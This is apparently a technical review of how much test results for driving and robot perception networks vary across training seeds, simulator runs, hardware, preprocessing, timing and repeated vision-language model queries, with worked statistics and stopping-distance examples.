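Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) retrained the network in *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*. They wanted to know whether driving would vary less if a separate perception model first simplified the image. Their perception model marks road, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians, green lights and red lights. The driving network receives this semantic map instead of the image, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize a road in rain.

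They trained each version with five seeds and tested it in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather.

| Traffic | Camera image: average success | Standard deviation (points) | Semantic map: average success | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 41.2% | about 8.7 | 81.2% | 5.4 |
| Regular | 30.4% | 6.2 | 69.6% | 3.6 |
| Dense | 5.6% | 7.1 | 24.8% | 6.3 |
| All three | 25.6% | 6.2 | 58.0% | 2.8 |

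With camera images, the best seed succeeded twice as often as the worst. Behl and colleagues say that semantic maps cut the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) by an order of magnitude, but their overall figures fall sixfold, from 0.24 to 0.04. Much of that drop comes from the higher average, as the standard deviation only roughly halved. With five networks of each kind, the difference in standard deviation is only suggestive (a p-value of about 0.16 if the scores follow a bell curve).

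The number of test drives provides better evidence for their claim. Each score in the last row rests on 150 drives, 50 at each traffic level. If the seeds are equally good and each network fails on its own random selection of drives, the binomial formula, applied to each traffic level and averaged, gives a standard deviation between networks of no more than about 3.4 points for camera images and 3.5 for semantic maps. The measured 6.2 points for camera images is well above that limit, so some of those networks probably drove worse than others. The 2.8 points for semantic maps is below the limit, so there is no sign that one seed was better overall, though retraining may still have changed which drives failed, as in case B earlier.

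Behl and colleagues used the five seeds only for the driving network. The same perception model produced the semantic maps for all five, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer retrains only the perception model.

### Large and small spreads in 2026

Newer studies disagree about how much the seed matters. The largest spread comes from Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. They trained driving policies in the MetaDrive simulator with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. They tested whether crashes would fall if the policies earned an extra reward for scenes that a model that compares images with text rated as safe-looking. They call a drive a catastrophe if its total collision cost exceeds four times the limit set for training.

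They trained two separate sets of networks with the same settings and tested each network on 50 drives. Across both sets, the share of drives that ended in catastrophe ranged from 8% to 50% on the easy level, from 6% to 44% on the medium level and from 0% to 48% on the hard level. The networks take as input 259 numbers that describe the car and its surroundings, and no images, so differences this large can arise without any perception model.

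Reusing a seed did not reproduce the result. The two sets shared four seeds on the hard level, yet their average catastrophe rates for those seeds differed by 11.5 points. The extra reward appeared to lower the rate on that level by 12.2 points, from 31.6% to 19.4%. Tetteh and Fleming therefore trust the direction of the effect more than its size. Even the direction should be treated with caution, because part of the gain may come from networks that hardly moved the vehicle. With the extra reward, 28.6% of drives had no collision cost and almost no reward for progress, and most of these drives came from two seeds. Without the extra reward, the share was 5.2%.

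At the other extreme, *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no difference between training runs. Its network proposes 64 paths for the next four seconds and picks the one it predicts will score best for safety, progress and comfort. Trained with three different seeds, the network scored 94.488, 94.502 and 94.492 out of 100 on the NAVSIM benchmark.

"Closed-loop" in the paper's title refers to feedback during training between the part that proposes paths and the part that ranks them. The test itself was not closed-loop in the sense used here. NAVSIM scores each path against a recorded scene without the car driving it, so a poor choice in one scene doesn't affect the next. The score is also exactly repeatable for a given network.

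Even so, the three averages are remarkably close. Ang and colleagues analyse 12,146 scenes, so a single scene that changes from full marks to zero moves the average by 0.008 points. The gap between the best and worst seeds is smaller than the effect of two such changes. If one network got full marks and another got zero on a random 1% of scenes, with each equally likely to be the one that succeeded, their averages would typically differ by about 0.09 points, six times the observed range. So the three networks either made nearly equivalent choices almost everywhere or had gains and losses that happened to cancel. Scores for individual scenes would show which happened, but the paper gives only the three averages.

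The network's plans were also inconsistent from one moment to the next, even though its average score was steady. A later version of the benchmark includes a sub-score for whether consecutive plans are consistent enough for a comfortable ride. The network scored only 35.0 on it, because it kept switching between paths it rated almost equally. Ang and colleagues then added a step that favours paths close to those of a second, less varied planner, and the sub-score rose to 75.5.

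In *MOVER*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a module to an existing planner to make better use of evidence from earlier frames, such as evidence of a pedestrian who is standing still. They trained it with three seeds and had it drive 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score averaged 96.52 with a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with an average of 95.92 for a control version that gave all parts of the scene equal weight. The module scored higher than the control on all three seeds, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.47 to 1.67, so Li and colleagues say they have not shown a safety gain in closed-loop driving.

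For robot manipulation, *TAVIS* (Spigler, 2026) compared simulated humanoid robots that move a head camera with robots that use a fixed camera. Spigler fine-tuned a large pre-trained policy for each camera and, for one of the robots, repeated the training with two more seeds. Averaged over five tasks, the moving camera was better in all of that robot's three runs, but its advantage ranged from 8 to 23 percentage points. On a task in which the robot looks at a coloured card to learn which object to lift, the advantage ranged from 28 to 59 points.

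A third result reversed across training runs. In a task where the robot must wait for a light to turn green before it lifts an object, the moving camera succeeded in 65.6% of 96 trials in the first run and the fixed one in 88.5%. Over the three training runs, the difference (moving minus fixed) ranged from −23 to +37 points. An interval based only on the number of trials in the first run would put the difference between about −34 and −11 points, which would look conclusive.

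Spigler used the same task to check whether his demonstrations might have put the fixed-camera policy at a disadvantage, since people had recorded them while looking through the robot's moving camera. A policy trained on new demonstrations recorded with the fixed camera succeeded in 39.6% of trials, compared with 52.1% for the original fixed-camera policy. He concludes that the original recordings did no harm. The check is weak because the 12.5-point difference is between single training runs, on the one task where he had found that retraining could change a comparison by 60 points.

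### Why the spreads differ so much

The last column below gives the largest standard deviation to expect if all seeds were equally good and failed on different drives at random. The MetaDrive and Bullet rows both use the extra reward. Bullet is a second simulator where Tetteh and Fleming tested their method on a car that has to reach a goal among puddles and a moving box.

| Test | Networks | Average | Standard deviation (points) | Expected from random failures, at most |
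|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA success, camera images | 5 | 25.6% | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| CARLA success, semantic maps | 5 | 58.0% | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| MetaDrive catastrophes, hard level | 15 | 22% | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Bullet catastrophes | 6 | 12.7% | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| MOVER driving score | 3 | 96.5 | 0.65 | not a pass rate |
| CLOVER plan score | 3 | 94.49 | 0.007 | not a pass rate |

The task clearly matters, because Tetteh and Fleming used the same training method in both simulators and only the MetaDrive networks differed by much more than chance. Bullet had 200 test drives per network instead of 50, which reduces the noise, but the last column already allows for that.

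Part of the reason may be the way errors accumulate along a route. Suppose a car has a chance $q$ of failing at each encounter with another road user, and a route has $m$ independent encounters. It completes the route with probability

$$(1-q)^m$$

With 20 encounters per route, a network that fails at 1% of encounters completes 82% of routes, and one that fails at 2% completes 67%. The same two networks would differ by only one percentage point, rather than 15, if a benchmark scored each encounter separately. Dense traffic adds encounters, which could help explain why pretraining steadied Codevilla and colleagues' networks in empty streets but hardly at all in dense traffic.

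The choice of score has a similar effect. CLOVER's score gives partial credit and averages over thousands of short scenes. A catastrophe rate counts each long drive as either a catastrophe or not, so a slightly worse collision can push a drive over the limit.

Training methods differ too. Li and colleagues fine-tuned all their networks from the same planner, which already drove well, and Ang and colleagues started from a pre-trained image network. Tetteh and Fleming's policies instead had to learn to drive through reinforcement learning, in which a network's early actions determine which situations it learns from. A network that stops after its first few crashes may never collect the experience it needs to learn to keep driving, which would fit the two seeds that produced most of the idle drives.

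This may also affect whether paired seeds help. The interval in *MOVER* implies a correlation of roughly 0.8 between the two versions' scores across seeds, though from only three pairs. In Tetteh and Fleming's ten seeds on the hard level, the correlation between results with and without the extra reward is about −0.3. Pairing those runs would not have made the comparison more precise, perhaps because two versions with the same seed soon have different experiences.

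None of these studies varied the task, the score and the training method separately, so how much each contributes is unknown. The 0.007-point figure from *CLOVER* is poor evidence that closed-loop driving is stable, because it comes from a test without feedback. The MetaDrive figures provide little evidence about planners fine-tuned from a good starting point.

### One fixed network, tested again

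A network's score can also change between runs without retraining. Codevilla and colleagues ran each NoCrash test three times because their version of CARLA had "significant non-determinism". The standard deviation was often 1 or 2 points, but for their own network in dense traffic in a new town with new weather, it was 8 points, with an average score of 24%.

Behl and colleagues measured both kinds of variation for their semantic-map method.

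| Traffic | Standard deviation across five training seeds | Standard deviation across three tests of one network |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.4 | 1 |
| Regular | 3.6 | 1 |
| Dense | 6.3 | 5 |

They call the training seed the primary cause of variance and the simulator a secondary one. Their figures support this in empty streets and regular traffic. In dense traffic, the variance is about 39 across training seeds and 25 across repeated tests of one network, so the variation between repeated tests may account for nearly two thirds of the variance that appears to come from training. That share is very uncertain because it comes from three tests of a single network, the best one. At the time, most papers on CARLA reported only the spread across repeated tests of one network, which leaves out the variation from retraining.

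### Why a simulator does not repeat itself

Many driving simulators use software written for video games. CARLA, for example, runs on Unreal Engine. A game has to keep up with the player, so when the processor is busy, the engine may take fewer and longer time steps. This changes the physics. Take a car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$. A simple simulator moves the car at its current speed for one step of length $\Delta t$ and then lowers the speed. The stopping distance is

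$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{v\,\Delta t}{2}$$

The first term is the correct distance and the second is the error caused by the step length. At 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the correct distance is 10 metres. The simulated car stops after 10.25 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds and after 10.5 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds. Real physics engines use better methods, but their results still depend on the step length.

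Processor load also affects what the network sees, because if the simulator doesn't wait for the network, a slow calculation delays the steering command by a frame. Rendering can add small differences too, for instance when a detailed texture loads one frame later than in an earlier run. Collisions then magnify these differences, because a slightly different angle of impact sends a car in a different direction.

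Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) measured the combined effect in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*. They repeated identical scenarios in CARLA and found that road users' paths, which should have been the same each time, deviated by up to 59 centimetres. The deviation stayed within 1 centimetre when they kept the computer's load below about 75% and ended each test at the first collision. A laboratory that runs many simulations at once on one machine to save time can easily exceed that load.

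Random traffic is another source of variation between runs. Tetteh and Fleming found that MetaDrive could draw new traffic at every restart even with the scenario seed fixed, so they fixed the traffic separately and started a fresh copy of the simulator for each drive. In Bullet, setting a seed had no effect on the starting positions, so they ran more drives instead.

A tester can remove much of the timing variation by fixing the time step and making the simulator wait for the network. However, a network that would detect a pedestrian too late on a real street then does as well in the test as a fast one, unless the tester adds the delay back.

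### Flaky scenarios

A deviation of 59 centimetres can change whether a test records a collision if the car passes a pedestrian at 30 centimetres, but not if it passes at 3 metres. Suppose the gap follows a bell curve across repeats, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The car then hits the pedestrian in about 0.1% of repeats if the average gap is 60 centimetres, and in 16% if it is 20 centimetres. The second scenario is a flaky test, one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails with nothing deliberately changed.

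How many flaky tests a team finds depends on how often it repeats them. If a scenario fails with probability $p$, then $k$ repeats include both a pass and a failure with probability

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

A scenario that fails one time in ten has an 18% chance of producing both a pass and a failure in two repeats, and a 65% chance in ten. A count of flaky tests is therefore hard to interpret without the number of repeats.

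In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2024) studied five test set-ups in two open-source simulators and found that flaky tests were common. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) also report flaky driving scenarios in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*.

Amini and colleagues were particularly concerned about automated searches for dangerous situations, and they found that flakiness significantly affected the results. Such a search tries many scenarios, keeps those in which the car came closest to a crash, and varies them further. If results are noisy, the search keeps some scenarios only because of an unlucky run, then spends time testing variations of them. It can also discard a dangerous scenario after one lucky run.

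Repeating every scenario would help, but it multiplies the simulation time. The researchers therefore trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky. On three set-ups, the classifiers reached F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 85%, 82% and 96%, and outperformed a simple method that ran each test at least twice.

A car that hits a pedestrian in one of ten almost identical simulated approaches has a narrow safety margin, and real approaches differ by more than a few centimetres. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the failure as a fault in the test, as software developers often do with flaky tests. The failure is a false alarm only if its cause couldn't happen on a road, such as a physics step that became too long because the computer was busy. Testers need to look at the recording to find the cause.

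### Separating the network from the simulator

To measure how much variation comes from training and how much from the simulator, researchers can train several networks and test each one several times on the same routes, as Reveron-Fonseca did with his mazes. For example, a team could train three networks and drive each through the same 100 routes four times.

| Network | Failures in four tests | Average | Variance between tests |
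|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 10, 9, 9 | 9 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 15, 13, 16, 12 | 14 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 10, 12, 9, 13 | 11 | 3.33 |

Nothing about a network changes between its four tests, so the variance within a row comes from the simulator. Its average is 2.4. The variance between the three row averages is 6.3, but this still includes a quarter of the simulator's variance, because each average comes from four tests. In general, with $R$ tests per network,

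$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{training}} = \text{Var}(\text{row averages}) - \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{simulator}}}{R}$$

Here the result is 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7. Training therefore accounts for about 70% of the variance of a single test score, and the simulator accounts for the rest. With one test per network, the team could measure only the total variance. Three networks are too few for a precise estimate.

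The best number of repeats depends on cost. If training a network costs $c_{\text{training}}$ and one test costs $c_{\text{test}}$, the average over all networks is most precise for a given budget when

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{training}}}{c_{\text{test}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{simulator}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}}$$

In the example, if training a network costs 50 times as much as a test, the formula gives between four and five tests per network. If a test costs as much as training, one test per network is enough, and the team should spend the rest of its money on more seeds. The formula is for judging a training method. A team judging the one network that will go into a vehicle should run all its tests on that network.

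The team should also keep the result of every drive. If network 2 fails a route all four times and the others never fail it, that suggests network 2 did not learn something it needed there. If every network fails a route occasionally, the route probably has a narrow margin for error. A route that all three networks fail in all 12 drives adds nothing to the variance, as in case A.

Tetteh and Fleming instead removed as much of the simulator's variation as they could. They fixed the traffic and started a fresh simulator for each drive, so the differences between their networks come mostly from training, and one test per network is enough to see them. But each network meets only one version of the traffic in each scenario. If a pedestrian always steps out at the same instant, that timing may happen to suit one network and not another, so even a perfectly repeatable result can depend on luck.

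### Using more than one simulator

Repeating a test in one simulator cannot reveal errors that the simulator makes every time, such as tyres that always grip too well. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues propose running the same tests in two simulators built with different technology and counting a failure only if both predict it. They tested a lane-keeping network this way and compared the predictions with a detailed simulation of a small physical car. Together, the two simulators predicted failures in the detailed simulation better than either did alone.

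Counting a failure only when both simulators report it removes many false alarms but misses some real failures. Suppose each simulator reports a failure in 10% of safe scenarios and detects 80% of real failures, and that their errors are independent. Both will then report a failure in 1% of safe scenarios, and both will detect 64% of real failures. Requiring agreement may suit a team with too many reported failures to investigate. For a safety decision, it makes more sense to examine every scenario on which the simulators disagree, after first repeating it in both, because two runs in the same simulator might also have disagreed.

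## Repeated trials of a fixed model on hardware, video and test tracks

Simulations usually leave out the vehicle's own computer, its real sensors and its brakes. Each can make a fixed network behave differently from one trial to the next. Researchers have mostly studied these effects one at a time, from rounding in a single multiplication to different results for the same stop sign.

### One network on different computers

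Two types of computer running the same network rarely produce identical outputs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compares three types of NVIDIA GPU on seven matrix multiplications, the main operation in most networks, using identical inputs. With 32-bit numbers and NVIDIA's standard library, none of the seven gave identical results on all three GPUs. Where two GPUs gave different results, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, but by less than five millionths of the output's scale. The paper's own routines gave identical results on all three GPUs.

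Differences that small would rarely move a detection across a threshold. Changing the number format has a larger effect. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes a system that measures cucumbers from camera and depth images. On a Jetson, a small NVIDIA computer, the system drew exactly the same boxes as on a laptop when both used 32-bit numbers. After TensorRT compiled the network for 16-bit numbers, the boxes moved by an average of 0.69 pixels. Intersection over union (IoU), the usual measure of agreement between two boxes, is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. It averaged 0.990 and was 0.946 in the worst case. A version that used 8-bit integers throughout did not work. Every other version found the cucumber in every image, so the test contained no object close enough to the threshold to be lost by switching between them.

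Non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicate detections, can amplify a small numerical difference. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for one object. The software keeps the box with the highest confidence score and deletes those that overlap it too much. Suppose two boxes for one cyclist score 0.61240 and 0.61241, and the second is 20 pixels wider. A rounding difference of 0.00002 can reverse their order, so the narrower box is kept and the cyclist's reported width drops by 20 pixels.

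*Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) describes a detector whose outputs on a CPU and a GPU agreed closely until the software sorted the boxes, after which the final detections differed. Using each box's position to break ties restored the agreement. This settles only exact ties, so rounding can still swap two boxes with nearly equal scores. Across 19 models, 72% of 672 comparisons passed, but that figure pools four tolerances, from a millionth to a thousandth, so it is a poor measure of how often a user would notice a difference.

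An average score can hide such changes, as it can after retraining. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) describes a check in which researchers reran a detector and compared the results with stored detections. The two performance curves differed by 0.00025 on average, well within the tolerance of 0.002, but only 97.4% of the individual detections matched, short of the 99% target the researchers had set in advance. They attribute the shortfall to processing images in batches instead of singly, and to a half-pixel offset in the stored coordinates. They also found that a setting left over from a speed test had switched part of the experiment to a different number format.

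Two TensorRT builds of the same network can differ even on the same machine. In *Non-deterministic TensorRT engine building*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer describes compiling the same detector several times on one device and getting different results for the same image. This is a single report, so it does not show how common the problem is.

Some chips avoid most of these problems. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports that Apple's chip for neural networks returned the same bytes in 200 repeats of several operations. Compiling the same program twice at the lowest optimisation level also made no difference, and neither did changing the other inputs in a batch. But *Energy-efficient operation of neural operators for virtual sensing* (2026) points out that a compiled network can be perfectly repeatable and still differ from the original network. Developers therefore need to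 test the compiled version that will go into the vehicle, not only the original.

### Changes before and after the network

Software also has to decode and resize each image before the network receives it. A JPEG file stores a picture as a sum of wave patterns, and some libraries convert these to pixels with a faster, less exact calculation. To resize the image, the software must estimate pixel values that the original does not contain, which it can do in many ways.

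*SysNoise* (2023) measures the effect of doing these things differently in deployment than in training. One of its tests used Faster R-CNN, an older detector that scored 37.36 mAP on COCO when deployment matched training.

| What differed from training | Loss (points of mAP) |
|---|---|
| Image decoder | 0.02 |
| Resizing method, average | 1.12 |
| Resizing method, worst | 3.15 |
| Colour conversion | 0.10 |
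| 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers | 0.10 |
| Method of enlarging the network's internal maps | 1.66 |
| Rounding the size of an internal map up instead of down | 3.14 |
| Convention for calculating box size | 2.39 |
| All of these together | 10.67 |

The worst resizing method lowered the detector's score by about 20 times the largest standard deviation that Wu and colleagues found between training seeds on the same dataset. Changing the decoder had almost no effect on this detector, although it lowered the accuracy of an image classifier with a similar network by about one point. With the worst resizing method, the drops from the individual mismatches add up to nearly the combined drop, so the mismatches hardly cancelled each other out in this example.

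A vehicle with the wrong resizing method makes the same errors every time, so repeating the test on that vehicle would not reveal them. Engineers can find them by running the same image files through both the training software and the vehicle's software and comparing the resulting boxes. The test included crude resizing methods that a careful developer would avoid, so the 10.67-point loss is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

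### When a correct answer comes late

A detection also has to arrive in time. In *CPT*, Liu, Wang and Shi timed eight networks for each of three driving tasks on more than 4,800 images. Processing times varied for all of the networks, most of all for two-stage object detectors, which first mark regions that might contain an object and then examine each one. The number of regions depends on the scene, so a busy street can take longer to process than an empty one.

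They also estimated how delay affects more than 400 detectors. When they scored each detector against the image it had received, slower detectors tended to be more accurate. When they scored it against the newest image at the time the answer was ready, accuracy fell as processing time rose. They estimated this second result by lowering each score by a fixed proportion for every 33 milliseconds of delay, based on the average change between frames of driving video, so the decline follows partly from the method.

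A delay can change what the vehicle does in two ways. The first is through sensor fusion, which combines results from different sensors and tasks if their time stamps are close enough. Liu, Wang and Shi give an example in which the limit is 100 milliseconds. The software's queue holds a limited number of messages, so if the camera network takes too long, the matching lidar message may already have left the queue. The planner then receives an object that only one sensor has confirmed, or no object at all.

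The delay also uses up braking distance. Take a car at 48.29 km/h (30 mph) that needs 37.3 metres to brake on a wet road, and a pedestrian who comes into view 40 metres ahead. The car covers 13.4 metres per second, so it has 0.2 seconds before it must brake. If detection and planning take 0.15 seconds, the car stops in time. If they take 0.25 seconds, it starts braking 0.66 metres too late. It then still has a speed of

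$$48.29 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.66}{37.3}} \approx 6.4 \text{ km/h}$$

when it reaches the pedestrian. The network gave the same correct answer both times. A log that recorded only the boxes would show no difference between a safe stop and a collision, so a repeated trial needs to record when each result arrived as well. The average time is not enough either, because a car that is usually fast can still be late at a crowded crossing.

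### Asking a vision-language model the same question again

Some robots now use vision-language models to judge whether a situation is dangerous. Unlike ordinary detectors, these models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) of their answer at random, according to probabilities that the network calculates. The same images and question can therefore produce different answers even if the arithmetic is identical.

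Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, measured how often this happens. They showed GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, short simulated clips from a camera on a robot's arm and another on a person's head. One task was to identify whether the robot was moving safely, touching a person or touching something else. The other was to warn of an imminent collision. They ran each task three times with the same 120 clips and the same wording.

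| | Current state | Early warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the three runs | 45.0%, 48.3%, 42.5% | 49.2%, 49.2%, 50.8% |
| Clips on which two runs disagreed, average | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Clips with the same answer in all three runs | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 44.2% | 50.0% |

The disagreement barely showed in the totals. In the first task, the model called 27, 28 and 27 clips safe, and the other two totals were almost as steady, yet the answer changed for about one clip in nine between any two runs. In case B of the earlier pedestrian example, decisions also changed between runs while the average stayed stable.

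The model also often repeated the same wrong answer. In the first task, all three answers agreed for 100 of the 120 clips, but the most common answer was right for only 53, so at least 47 clips got the same wrong answer three times. The same calculation gives at least 42 for the early-warning task. Taking the most common answer hardly changed the accuracy in either task because most of the errors were consistent. A monitor that used agreement between runs as a sign of correctness would often accept wrong answers.

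False alarms varied more. Among the 12 clips in which a person came close but nobody was about to be hit, the model warned of a human collision in 7 to 10, depending on the run. Wang, Xu and Huang conclude that variation between runs adds little to the uncertainty of an average over 450 clips, because the choice of clips matters more. That is right for comparing models, but a 10% chance of a different answer is a much larger concern for a robot beside a particular person. They also found that changing the wording of the question or the format of the answer altered about as many answers as asking the same question again. They repeated runs of only one model in one set-up, so other models could be more or less consistent.

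Average scores were steadier across runs when models had to find objects. *BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models on drawing boxes around objects described in words, such as "the biggest mug". Each model ran three times on 1,400 pairs of images and descriptions. The standard deviation of the overall score was at most 0.6 points for flat boxes in the image and at most 1.2 points for three-dimensional boxes, which require the model to estimate distance and size. Results on single groups of images varied more; Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 60.9 with a standard deviation of 4.4 on one set of industrial parts.

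Hodan and colleagues also tested specialised programs for three-dimensional boxes. Nearly all of these had standard deviations of 0.1 points or less across runs. The best of those run repeatedly scored 19.6, while the best vision-language model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 60.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Choosing the most repeatable method would have meant choosing a much less accurate one. Another model, Qwen3.5, drew its two-dimensional boxes about 4% of the image width too far to the right on every dataset. Repeated runs did not reveal this error, because the model's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points.

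These averages do not show how often a model finds a particular mug in one run and misses it in the next.

### Flicker between video frames

A detector may find a car in one video frame, lose it in the next and find it again in the third, even though the network is the same and the scene has hardly changed. Engineers call this instability flicker. It can also affect the position of the bounding box. At ten frames per second, a jump of 20 centimetres from one frame to the next makes a parked car appear to move at 2 metres per second. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) shows an example in which shaking boxes led the software to predict that a stationary vehicle was about to merge into traffic.

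The proposed Stability Index compares the detector's best boxes for one labelled object in two successive frames. To account for the object's real motion, it expresses each predicted box relative to the true one and places both predictions in a common coordinate system. It then compares their positions, sizes and headings separately, each time making the other two properties identical and calculating the IoU of the resulting boxes. If the headings differ by 45 degrees or more, the heading score is zero.

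The last part is the change in confidence from $c_1$ to $c_2$. Detectors use different ranges of confidence, so the method divides the change by the distance between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the detector's scores:

$$\text{SI}_c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|c_1 - c_2|}{c^{0.99} - c^{0.01}}\right), \qquad \text{SI} = \text{SI}_c \times \frac{\text{SI}_{\text{position}} + \text{SI}_{\text{size}} + \text{SI}_{\text{heading}}}{3}$$

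Suppose the box of a 4.5-metre car shifts by 0.3 metres along its length, and the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on a range of 0.9. The position part is 4.2/4.8, or 0.875, and the confidence part is 0.667. If size and heading stay the same, the index is 0.64. The same shift for a pedestrian's 0.6-metre box gives a position part of 0.33 and an index of 0.52. A given jump therefore lowers the index more for a small object.

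Since the index compares the errors in two frames, a constant error does not lower it. A detector that always places a cyclist a metre too far to the left, with the same confidence, gets a perfect score. The index therefore has to be read together with accuracy.

Wang, Meng and colleagues tested 11 detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of driving recordings. The stability index, which runs from 0 to 100, ranged from 80.5 to 84.9 for vehicles, 66.1 to 76.5 for cyclists and 62.0 to 74.7 for pedestrians. For the detector they examined more closely, stability fell with distance and rose with the number of laser points on the object.

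Across the 11 detectors, the stability index correlates strongly with the accuracy score, at 0.83 for vehicles, 0.90 for pedestrians and 0.85 for cyclists. The paper nevertheless says there is no evident correlation between stability and accuracy, citing exceptions. TransFusion, which uses cameras as well as lidar, was the most accurate detector for vehicles but only the seventh most stable. In this comparison, accuracy is a good guide to stability overall, but it can mislead a developer about a particular detector.

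*Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) describes a similar score for networks that map lane lines and kerbs as the vehicle drives. The score combines whether a line stays above the detection threshold from frame to frame with how much its position and shape jitter.

Flicker differs from execution variance because successive frames are different inputs, so even a network with perfectly repeatable arithmetic can flicker badly. Flicker is still useful evidence about repeated trials, since two approaches to the same crossing will differ by at least as much as two successive frames.

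### The distance at which detection becomes reliable

How far away a car can rely on its detections matters for braking. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a detector that follows a car on a motorway. Its confidence was always at least 0.90 at close range, but beyond about 70 metres it fluctuated and sometimes fell as low as 0.24. A vehicle with a confidence threshold of 0.4 would therefore have lost the car and found it again.

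Their measure, Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD), expresses such fluctuations as a distance in metres. Each frame first gets a score $y$, the detector's confidence multiplied by the IoU of its box and the true box. For example, a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 give a score of 0.72. Plotted against distance, the scores are scattered but generally fall as the object gets further away.

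The method fits a smooth curve to the scores, which gives the average score $\mu(x)$ at each distance $x$. It then uses a statistical test to find the distance at which the scatter around the curve changes most clearly, splits the data there, and repeats the test on each part until it finds no further changes. The standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores in each part describes how unsteady the detector is over that range.

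Finally, the user chooses the lowest acceptable score, $y^*$, and the probability $p^*$ with which the detector has to exceed it. The PCD is the greatest distance at which it does:

$$\text{PCD} = \max\{x : P(y > y^*) > p^*\}, \qquad P(y > y^*) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x) - y^*}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. Suppose the average score falls steadily according to $\mu(x) = 0.95 - 0.004x$, with $x$ in metres, and the standard deviation beyond 60 metres is 0.10. With $y^* = 0.5$ and $p^* = 0.5$, the PCD is 112 metres. If the user requires a probability of 0.9 instead, the average has to be 1.28 standard deviations above 0.5, and the PCD falls to about 80 metres. To compare detectors without choosing one pair of thresholds, Jiang and colleagues also average the PCD over many pairs.

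Jiang and colleagues tested PCD on the Virginia Smart Roads, a test site that can produce artificial rain. They recorded 1,231 images from a car, showing a red saloon and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 metres. The conditions were clear daylight, rain in daylight, rain at night, and rain at night under streetlights. The rain fell at 64 millimetres per hour. Ten existing networks, five for detecting objects and five for outlining them, processed the images without further training. Jiang and colleagues report that the average PCD differed between conditions in ways that the usual scores did not reflect. In one example, rain in daylight substantially shortened the distance at which the detector Grounding DINO could reliably detect the saloon.

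That example uses a probability of 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the probability is above 0.5 exactly when the average is above $y^*$, whatever the standard deviation. The shorter distance therefore shows that rain lowered the average score, but not whether the scores also became less steady. A probability of 0.9 or 0.95 would account for the fluctuations and suit a safety claim better. The test also included no dry night, so it cannot show how darkness affects the detectors when it isn't raining.

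Another weakness of the definition is that it picks the greatest distance that meets the rule, even if the detector fails the rule at a closer one. A network that misses a pedestrian between 30 and 40 metres but detects one beyond that could still have a PCD of 80 metres. Engineers who use the measure should check that the rule also holds at every shorter distance.

These tests show scatter between frames taken at similar distances, and neighbouring frames are not independent trials. To measure execution variance, a team would have to drive the same approach many times in the same rain and compare the scores at each distance. It could then use the spread between drives in the PCD formula.

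### Five detectors at a stop sign

Vassilev, Hasan and their colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, connect detection distance to braking. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), they consider a car that has to stop at a stop sign. For a speed $s$ in km/h, a reaction time $r$ in seconds and a friction coefficient $f$, they calculate

$$\text{stopping distance} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250f}$$

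The first term is how far the car travels before it brakes, and the second is how far it travels while braking. At 48.29 km/h with a reaction time of one second, the first term is 13.4 metres. On dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.75, braking takes another 12.4 metres, for a total of 25.84 metres. On wet asphalt with a coefficient of 0.25, braking takes 37.3 metres, for a total of 50.72 metres.

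The detector must therefore recognise the sign from almost twice as far away when the road is wet. At that distance the sign covers only about a quarter as many pixels, and the rain may also obscure it. The paper also cites tests of automated vehicles in California with average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.54 seconds. A vehicle moving at 48.29 km/h travels 7.2 metres in one standard deviation.

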